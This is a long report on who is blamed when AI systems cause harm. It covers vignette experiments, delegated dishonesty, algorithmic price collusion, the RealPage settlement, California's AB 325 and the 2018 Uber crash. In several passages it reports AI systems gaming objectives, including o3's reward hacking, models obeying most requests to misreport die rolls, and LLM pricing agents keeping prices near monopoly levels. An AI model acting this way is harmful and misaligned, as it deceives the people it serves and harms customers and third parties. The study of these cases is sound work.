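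Blame for the AI depended mainly on what participants thought about blaming machines. The researchers sorted the written reasons that 993 people gave for their ratings of the AI. The 443 people who stressed that humans had built the system or that it had only followed its programming blamed the AI about one point less than others did, and the developer half a point more. Another 174 people rejected the idea of blaming software, and they blamed the AI 1.4 points less. Those who emphasised the machine's own part in the decision blamed it 1.8 points more. Including these reasons in the researchers' statistical model increased the share of variation in blame for the AI that it accounted for from 3% to 44%.

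These figures overstate how much the reasons explain. Someone who writes that "the system is to blame" is repeating a rating as much as explaining it, and people may think of a justification only after choosing a number. Lima and colleagues tried to test directly whether seeing an AI as bound by its programming makes people blame it less. They told some participants that the AI had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely changed how autonomous people thought the system was, so the researchers dropped the comparison. The evidence for the link therefore remains correlational. It also shows that many laypeople reason about a hospital's AI much as engineers reasoned about the boat.

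Some people are quite willing to treat a machine as a wrongdoer. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 513 people in the US read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the story, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. In half the stories, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The outcome also varied. In half the stories, many local people fell seriously ill, while in the rest heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt.

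Participants thought the action equally wrong whether a robot, a human or a company had done it. In most versions they blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two, which they blamed almost equally. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected their judgements far more than which of the three Jarvis was. Participants were also willing to say that the robot knew, and did not switch to a figurative sense of the word when Stuart and Kneer offered weaker wordings, such as "knew" in quotation marks. If people react in the same way to real systems, METR's evidence that o3 could recognise its plan as unwanted would make the public blame the model more.

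Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which is odd because people usually blame a wrongdoer more when the harm actually happens. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants sensed the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

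### When a person and a machine share control

In the bank story, it is clear who chose the crime, but real accidents often involve errors by both a machine and the person using it. In those cases, people tend to blame the machine less than the person. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon et al., 2020) studied cars with two drivers, a main driver who steers and a second driver who watches and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. In every story the car kills a pedestrian, and participants rated both drivers from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death.

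In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants then rated the human about 17 points more blameworthy than the machine. This result appeared among 786 people and again among another 382.

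A human's presence seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. In the second experiment, a machine driving alone scored 75.6. It scored 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching it, and 48.5 when a human drove and the machine was supposed to watch. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will underreact to faulty AI in cars that people are meant to supervise. The supervisor could also become a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

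In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and that the effect was the same for humans and machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third study, greater blame for one went with less blame for the other. This agrees with what Awad and colleagues found when only one driver made a mistake, so the two sets of experiments conflict less than their main findings suggest. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, humans were blamed more than machines when both drivers had erred and one of them was supposed to supervise. Supervision can't fully explain this, because the machine was blamed less even when it was the supervisor.

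People also assign a human more responsibility when the human's teammate is an AI, even if nobody knows which of them made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, told participants about a team of either two humans or a human and an AI that processed bank loans. An audit had found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than they could repay, but the story didn't say which member had made it. In one study, 602 participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members. The human received about 65 points out of 100 when paired with an AI, compared with 51 to 54 when paired with another human.

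People did this even at their own expense. Another 296 participants imagined that they were on the team, and gave themselves 58.9 points when their partner was an AI but 48.5 when it was a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute much of the effect to perceived autonomy. In the study with 602 people, the belief that the human had more freedom to decide than the AI statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

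Taken with the bank robbery case, this suggests that people blame the AI when they are told it chose the harmful act, but tend to assume that the human had the discretion when they aren't told who chose. For most real harms, the public starts without that information, because it takes an investigation to establish what the system did by itself.

### Whether blaming the machine excuses the company

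A company might benefit if the public saw its product as a wrongdoer. In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre gave early Covid vaccines to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, and its leaders blamed a "very complex" algorithm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used this case and others like it to test whether people place less blame on those behind a system when the system seems to have a mind.

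In one experiment with 163 participants, some read about a vaccine-allocation system described as a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. Others read about a plain program. A second scenario, about censored news, made the same comparison. Participants rated how much each party was at fault, from 1 to 7. The human biography raised the AI's average rating from 2.4 to 3.0 and did not lower any other party's. The company's average rose from 5.6 to 6.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

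In the next experiment's scenario, a video company's AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. This time, 101 participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its management team, the programmer, the company and the government. When the AI was called Tony and could "make intentional decisions", its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

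Because this scale divides a fixed total of blame, a larger share for the AI means a smaller share for others. The evidence that the company's share fell is also weak, because the drop was significant (p = 0.045) only on a one-tailed test, which counts changes in one direction alone. A standard two-tailed test would have roughly doubled the p-value, putting it above the usual 0.05 threshold. Joo urges caution because the result depends on how people record their blame. Even with a name and a hobby, the AI received much less blame than the company.

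Lima and colleagues let participants rate each party independently and found that people who stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more. Some may have thought of the AI and its developer as one party, while others may have seen the developer as a supervisor responsible for a subordinate. On this evidence, people who blame a machine do not usually excuse the developer unless the questionnaire makes them choose between them.

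### Why the experiments disagree

The number of parties that participants can blame matters as much as the type of scale. The AI that robbed a bank scored 78.4 out of 100 for blame when the only other option was a user who had made a vague request. Joo's video system received between 6% and 10% of the blame when participants could also choose a programmer, a management team, a company and a government. Either figure quoted alone would mislead readers about how much the public blames machines. The two figures can't be converted into each other, because participants in the bank study could have given both parties 100.

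Researchers also use different comparisons when they say that people blame a machine more or less. Carro and Lagnado compared the AI with its user in the same story. Stuart and Kneer compared a robot with a human who did the same thing in a different version. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human one. These comparisons could give different results without contradicting each other. In Carro and Lagnado's data, people blamed the AI more than the user, Brown, in the original story, but less than they blamed Brown when he took the AI's role.

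Blame also depends on the setting. Carro and Lagnado list earlier studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and one in healthcare that found little difference between humans and AI. Stuart and Kneer describe runaway-trolley experiments in which a robot or a person could sacrifice one life to save several. Participants tended to blame robots more than humans for failing to make the sacrifice, and humans more for making it. People seem to expect different things of machines in different jobs, so a finding about cars may not apply to a chatbot or a hospital's scoring system.

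Perceived autonomy is a factor in most of these results, but researchers have found it hard to control. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, describe an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even though this behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. In Lima and colleagues' study, a sentence about machine learning did not create a similar impression of autonomy. Carro and Lagnado's much more vivid story, in which the AI "took the initiative", changed the ratings by more than 25 points. Anyone who describes an incident to the public therefore has some influence over whom people blame, since the same behaviour can be made to sound like initiative or like the output of a program.

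Opinions may also have changed since some of the experiments. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when few participants had talked to an AI that could plausibly pass for a colleague. No experiment here repeated the same story in different years, so differences between their results could reflect either changing attitudes or differences in design.

### How people judge human loopholes

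The human behaviour most like reward hacking is exploiting a loophole, which means doing what someone literally asked while knowing that they wanted something else. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) describes a child who was told to put a tablet down, laid it on the table and went on watching a film. Bridgers and her colleagues surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that such behaviour was common and varied. They propose that people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they feel pressure to cooperate.

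Exploiting a loophole is useful because other people punish it less than open refusal. Both adults and children expect someone who does it to get into less trouble than someone who openly refuses. Later experiments confirmed this for neutral requests, but when a request concerned a moral matter, 360 participants judged exploiting a loophole to be as bad as disobeying.

None of the participants in these experiments judged a machine, but the results fit the bank story well. An AI that robs a bank when asked to make money has complied with the request, and participants gave little credit for that kind of compliance. By the same reasoning, we would expect people to be more forgiving of a model that cheats on a programming test than of one that harms a third party, even if both exploited their instructions in the same way.

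Comparing the machine to the child with the tablet requires the machine to understand what the other person wanted, as the child plainly did. OpenAI's boat agent had no such understanding, so it is closer to a child too young to follow the request. The comparison is more reasonable for o3, but these experiments cover only blame for the person who exploits an instruction, not for the person who worded it badly. Parents rarely get blamed for failing to say "and turn it off", but a company that trains a model on millions of automatically scored tasks has more reason to check its wording.

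### From vignettes to juries

Awad and colleagues wanted to predict how juries would treat accidents involving automated cars. They argue that if jurors blame a machine less whenever a human was also at fault, court verdicts may set safety standards too low, and federal rules might work better. The concern is reasonable, but ratings of a short story are weak evidence of how a jury would decide.

Experimenters tell participants what happened. Carro and Lagnado deliberately spelled out what each party had done, to remove doubt about the evidence. In a trial, the parties argue over those facts, with expert witnesses on each side, and jurors may never learn whether the system chose a harmful act or a person steered it to that act. A judge also gives jurors legal tests to apply, such as whether a company took reasonable care, which is a narrower question than how much blame it deserves. Under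 strict liability, jurors may not need to find fault.

Jurors must also discuss the case and agree, or nearly agree, on an answer. Participants in these experiments answered alone, and their scores were often spread across most of the scale. An average of 45 for Henry Brown does not predict what twelve people would decide after those who would give him 10 argued with those who would give him 80. The ratings also didn't make anybody pay or go to prison, and Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that such answers may not match what people do when a decision has real consequences.

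The largest difference between these experiments and a trial is that a court cannot hold an AI system liable. Jurors who think the AI deserves most of the blame have to assign it to the developer, the deployer or the user, or to no one. In many US states, juries in injury cases divide fault by percentage, much as Joo's participants did, but they cannot assign a share to the machine. Awad and colleagues came closest to testing whom people blame when they cannot blame the machine. They asked some participants to rate the car's manufacturer instead of the car, but pooled the two sets of answers, so their results do not show whether people transfer a machine's blame to its manufacturer.

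## Machines told only to make money

Henry Brown, the user in the bank story, does not seem to have thought about how the AI would get his money. Other people leave the means unstated because the most profitable ones are dishonest or illegal, and they would rather not ask for them explicitly. A company also has less reason to look for a fault that earns it money. OpenAI gained nothing from the boat that went in circles, but a company whose software finds a forbidden way to make money keeps the money, at least until someone objects.

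### A dial from accuracy to profit

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine can work out the details. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every spot they reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting a six every time paid 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

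| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

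A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures among those who did.

The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. Anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat, whereas a rule-writer had to enter a false number to count as cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

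Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by a conflict between wanting money and wanting to seem honest, both to oneself and to others. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has written down a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can claim to have only stated a preference, because the program decides which rolls to change. This explanation fits the choices people made, although the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked about guilt and other moral feelings.

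A human assistant might refuse to cheat, so the researchers also compared how people and machines responded to the same requests. In ordinary language, 390 participants wrote instructions for a person and for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants requested no more cheating from the chatbot than from the person. In this die-roll task and a similar one about declaring taxable income, other people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost a bonus by refusing. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 obeyed about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

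General reminders about fairness did little to stop three of the four models from misreporting die rolls. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on doing so at the end of the user's own instructions, but a dishonest user would be unlikely to add one. A dishonest manager who uses such a model therefore avoids the check that a reluctant employee would have provided.

### Negligence or intent

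Someone who turned the dial all the way to profit was more than negligent, because they knew what would happen and probably wanted it. The researchers had explained how the program worked, and the only way to earn more than 35 cents was to misreport the rolls. Many legal systems also have a doctrine called wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they had known the truth, so that they can't escape blame by arranging to be ignorant.

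Most commercial goals can be met honestly. A shopkeeper who tells a program to maximise profit might expect it to reduce waste or stock more popular goods. If the program defrauds customers instead, the shopkeeper may have been negligent, or reckless if there had been warnings. The same instruction can be innocent or close to intentional wrongdoing, depending on what the person giving it believed the program would do.

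How someone came to give a machine a loose goal is also evidence of how much they are to blame. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they were offered. People took advantage of vagueness when they had it, but they didn't seek it out. Someone who replaces a precise instruction with a looser one, for instance by deleting a line that forbids misleading customers, looks much more culpable.

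Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, took a similar view of price-fixing in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Glad argued that intent depends on whether people knowingly used a system to do what they could not lawfully do themselves. People who give vague instructions may still receive less blame from the public, since participants in the bank experiments blamed Brown much less for asking for money than for ordering the hacking.

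### How two pricing programs keep prices high

Pricing software raises a harder problem, because a seller can benefit from a forbidden result without wanting or expecting it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which each seller left its prices to a separate learning program. The programs could not communicate, and each program's only reward was its seller's profit.

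The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table estimating how much profit every possible price would eventually bring in every situation. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging price p in situation s, a program updated one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′)]

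Here s′ is the next situation, α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ (0.95) is the weight on future profit. Because the formula includes the value of the next situation, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit today but lowers it later. The programs chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less.

To see what they learned, imagine 100 potential customers and two sellers, A and B, whose goods cost 1 each to supply. Under the study's demand formula, A sells:

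q_A = 100 × e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_B)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 accounts for customers who buy from neither seller. A's profit is (p_A − 1) × q_A. The table applies the formula to some of the study's prices and to an illustrative price cut by A.

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: neither gains by changing price alone | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
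| Monopoly: one owner sets both prices | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A price on which the programs often settled | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| A cuts its price for one round | 1.60 | 1.78 | 35.5 | 22.5 |
| The next round, approximately | 1.54 | 1.54 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

A gains 3.2 by undercutting B but loses 7.3 in the next round, when B cuts its own price. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to make such a cut, prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. A program forced to cut its price from 1.78 lost an average of 3% to 4% of its total profit, with later rounds given less weight.

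Across different learning settings, pairs of programs captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. In the version the researchers studied most closely, the share was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a price cut, stayed close to competitive prices. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which economists regard as the essence of collusion.

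Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found similarly high prices. Cutting the price for a single round was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price, its rival also responded by cutting its own in 960 pairs, although there was no undercutting to punish. They then calculated each program's best plan against its rival's fixed strategy. That plan would have increased profit by an average of 17.5%, so the supposed threat would not have deterred a seller who could predict the rival's reactions. They argue that the programs kept prices high because they had stopped experimenting before discovering that plan.

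Calvano and colleagues argued that a drift back to the old prices could not easily explain why both programs cut prices further after a small initial cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that in nine pairs out of ten, the programs would return to the same prices from any starting point. If the reply is right, these programs are harder to describe as members of a cartel, though customers pay the same high prices either way.

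### Language models given the same goal

Q-learning programs learn slowly. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, and a seller could lose a lot of money while they experimented. Language models don't have this limitation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each seller in the same kind of market. They told it that its "TOP PRIORITY" was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a machine.

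Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far they rose. A prompt with an instruction not to take actions that would undermine profitability led to profits close to those of a monopoly. With another prompt, which included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

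The models also wrote plans for the next round, and some plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. Plans to undercut the competitor led to lower prices.

In practice, models may have other ways to coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate and used this to collude. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that when models chose how much to sell of each of several products, they divided the market among themselves.

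A merchant could use such a model in good faith. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said no. A merchant who relied on that answer would have a better excuse than Köbis's participants, who could see that more profit meant more lying. The excuse is weaker for a large company that tries several prompts and keeps the most profitable one, because it may be selecting for collusion even if no one there calls it that.

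### Whom to blame when nobody agreed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement, though prosecutors don't have to show that defendants knew price-fixing was a crime. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and keep their prices high without any contact generally don't break the law. Calvano and colleagues observe that authorities tolerate such behaviour partly because they think people find it very hard to sustain. Programs may sustain it much more easily, but two sellers who independently buy pricing software still haven't agreed on anything.

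One answer is to hold each seller strictly liable for the result. The seller chose the objective, receives the profit and can monitor the prices. A rule that depended on what the seller knew would give it a reason not to look, and strict liability would remove that reason. But it is hard to prove that prices are too high, since a seller may have raised them because of higher costs or stronger demand. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain the software and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager.

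A court testing a seller's pricing program would have to include the competitors' software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. Programs scored 0.67 with the partners they had trained with, but only 0.13 when paired with unfamiliar programs and prevented from learning further. A court that tested one seller's program by itself could easily clear software that had been overcharging customers for years.

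Another answer is to blame a supplier that serves several competitors. The supplier controls the design and may see confidential data from all of them. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub, the sellers as the spokes and an agreement among the sellers as the rim. According to Glad, the cases depend on whether the sellers had such an agreement. In December 2024 a Seattle court refused to dismiss a price-fixing claim involving software from Yardi Systems. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels.

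This approach works less well for a general-purpose language model. Glad suggests that a model trained on competitors' confidential data could become a hub if the competitors know about it. But in Fish and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI did not train its models on the sellers' queries, and the two sellers shared no private information. A claim against OpenAI would have to treat the model's tendency to avoid starting price wars as a design defect, yet avoiding them might be sensible advice for a single seller.

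Regulators could also ban particular designs. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues called for a change of policy in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, and asked computer scientists, economists and lawyers to work out the details. Deciding what to ban is difficult. Forbidding programs to remember competitors' prices would prevent punishment, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which programs that could not punish still reached high prices. They also cite a more promising result from Asker and colleagues, in which short-sighted programs reached competitive prices when they learned from estimates of what other prices would have earned, as well as from the price they had charged.

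Rules about prompts look less promising. Fish and colleagues told a model that earlier profit was better than later profit, which in theory should make collusion less attractive. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often.

A duty to test seems more practical than a list of banned designs, and it would treat pricing software much like any other system whose objective leaves something out. Sellers would have to repeat the tests because programs that keep learning can start colluding after release. Calvano and colleagues found that programs given new partners recovered much of their extra profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

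### What the RealPage settlement changed

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused it of helping them fix rents by sharing their pricing information, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). The case therefore concerned a shared supplier and pooled data, not programs that had each learned to collude. Köbis and colleagues list the software among profit-seeking machines that broke the law, but RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*.

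Under the settlement, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. It may train its software only on rental data at least 12 months old, and it may not report rental pricing for any area smaller than a state. ProPublica, which investigated the software in 2022, reported that RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor will oversee the company for three years. RealPage said it had "already made or planned" the changes (RISMedia, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

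The government also sued six large landlords that used the software, and RealPage agreed to cooperate in the case against them. The court approved a settlement with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*) and issued a consent judgment against another landlord, LivCor, by July.

Because RealPage settled, the court never decided whether the company had broken the law. The settlement did not end lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee. Glad warns that a civil settlement does not rule out criminal charges in other cases where prosecutors can prove an agreement. The terms mainly restrict data and certain features, so landlords can still use software that aims for the highest revenue. Most of these restrictions would not apply if such software learned to keep rents high using only public prices.

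### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition law. AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more persons, that relies on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing another business to adopt its recommendations.

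The legislature considered stricter versions of the law. An analysis by a California Assembly committee describes a draft that would have covered some users who "should know" about an algorithm's improper purpose or use, which is close to a negligence standard. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that legislators also dropped a proposed ban on algorithms that use competitors' confidential data. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the final law may forbid little that was not already illegal, because it still requires conspiracy or coercion.

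The law does make it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers. This could matter a great deal when the evidence is inside a company's software, because plaintiffs usually can't demand internal records until a court allows the case to proceed.

AB 325 does not cover a seller whose own program learns to collude. Paul Weiss, another law firm, notes that the law does not affect businesses' proprietary pricing tools. It is less clear whether the law covers two merchants who use the same language model. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm, because both use it and it takes competitors' prices into account. Even so, if each merchant told it only to maximise profit, neither would break the law unless someone could prove that they had conspired or that one had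 coerced the other.

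## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, to take over if the software made a mistake. She was the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

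The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency looks for causes to recommend safety improvements. It does not assign fault, and US law bars using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### The last six seconds

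The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted where it would go, and planned a route around it. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | What the software predicted or did |
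|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Predicted no path; object not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Treated the object as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Treated it as stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched between those two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Treated it as stationary |
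| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Treated it as stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Predicted a collision; held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

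Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

Darkness explains little of this. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood near Herzberg's path in similar clothes, holding a bicycle. The officer driving could see the one with the bicycle from 194 metres away, whereas the car's radar first detected Herzberg at about 107 metres.

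### Rules the software followed

The car's computers recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Most of what the software did in those seconds followed from choices Uber's engineers had made.

To predict an object's path, the software combined the object's recent positions with a goal typical of its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally assigned the goal of following that lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal, so the software could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Objects labelled "other" had no goal either, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's label changed repeatedly, so the software kept losing the record of her movement towards the car's lane.

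Uber had another set of rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take very hard or abrupt braking. This meant decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the car's maximum on a good surface, or changing the deceleration at more than 5 metres per second cubed. In these situations, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the safety driver during that second. Uber told NTSB investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

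After the delay, the software would brake hard if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly, but a British research centre that restaged the crash on a test track also found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

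With both kinds of emergency braking limited, the safety driver was the main protection. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one driver, with a tablet for the recording, so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people in each car.

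### A bad objective or bad eyesight

The braking rule comes closest to a misspecified objective. It was meant to keep people safe, but it depended only on whether a collision would happen, not on how severe it would be. A collision at 39 mph counted the same as one at 15 mph, so once the software could no longer avoid Herzberg, the rule did not require hard braking.

The one-second delay is easier to defend. A car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous, and other drivers had already run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable, but criticised Uber for combining it with a policy of not braking when braking could only soften an impact.

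These rules differ from the rewards given to OpenAI's boat agent or the pricing programs because engineers wrote them directly and no program learned to exploit them. The investigators do not describe any score that the car was designed to maximise. But the system failed in a similar way, because it met its specification while defeating the purpose behind it.

Labelling a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle was a perception failure. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about its cause. In one passage it says the software mislabelled Herzberg because she was not at a crosswalk, and in another it blames the general difficulty of recognising objects. The error need not have been fatal. If the software had kept her earlier positions each time it changed her label, it would have had a record of something moving steadily across the road.

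The failure to predict her path probably mattered more than the delay. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping from 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) at the maximum permitted deceleration takes:

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The car therefore couldn't have stopped in time within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, even without the delay. Under the limit on abruptness, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking from a steady speed. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph.

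After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake in emergencies without delay, even if only to reduce the force of a collision. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber had improved both the perception and the rules, the simulation does not show how much each improvement contributed.

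Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they regularly met such pedestrians. The company trained the drivers for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies, and relied on them to deal with the hazard. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm, by contrast, may not have known what its objective left out.

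### Who answered for the death

Within days, Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez, the safety driver. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

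In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona means causing a death through a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment requires recklessness, but it is a lesser offence here because it covers putting someone at risk and does not require proof that the defendant caused a death.

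Between the prosecutor's letter and the charge, the NTSB had published a much broader account. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed several contributing causes:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks
- its poor oversight of safety drivers
- its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails
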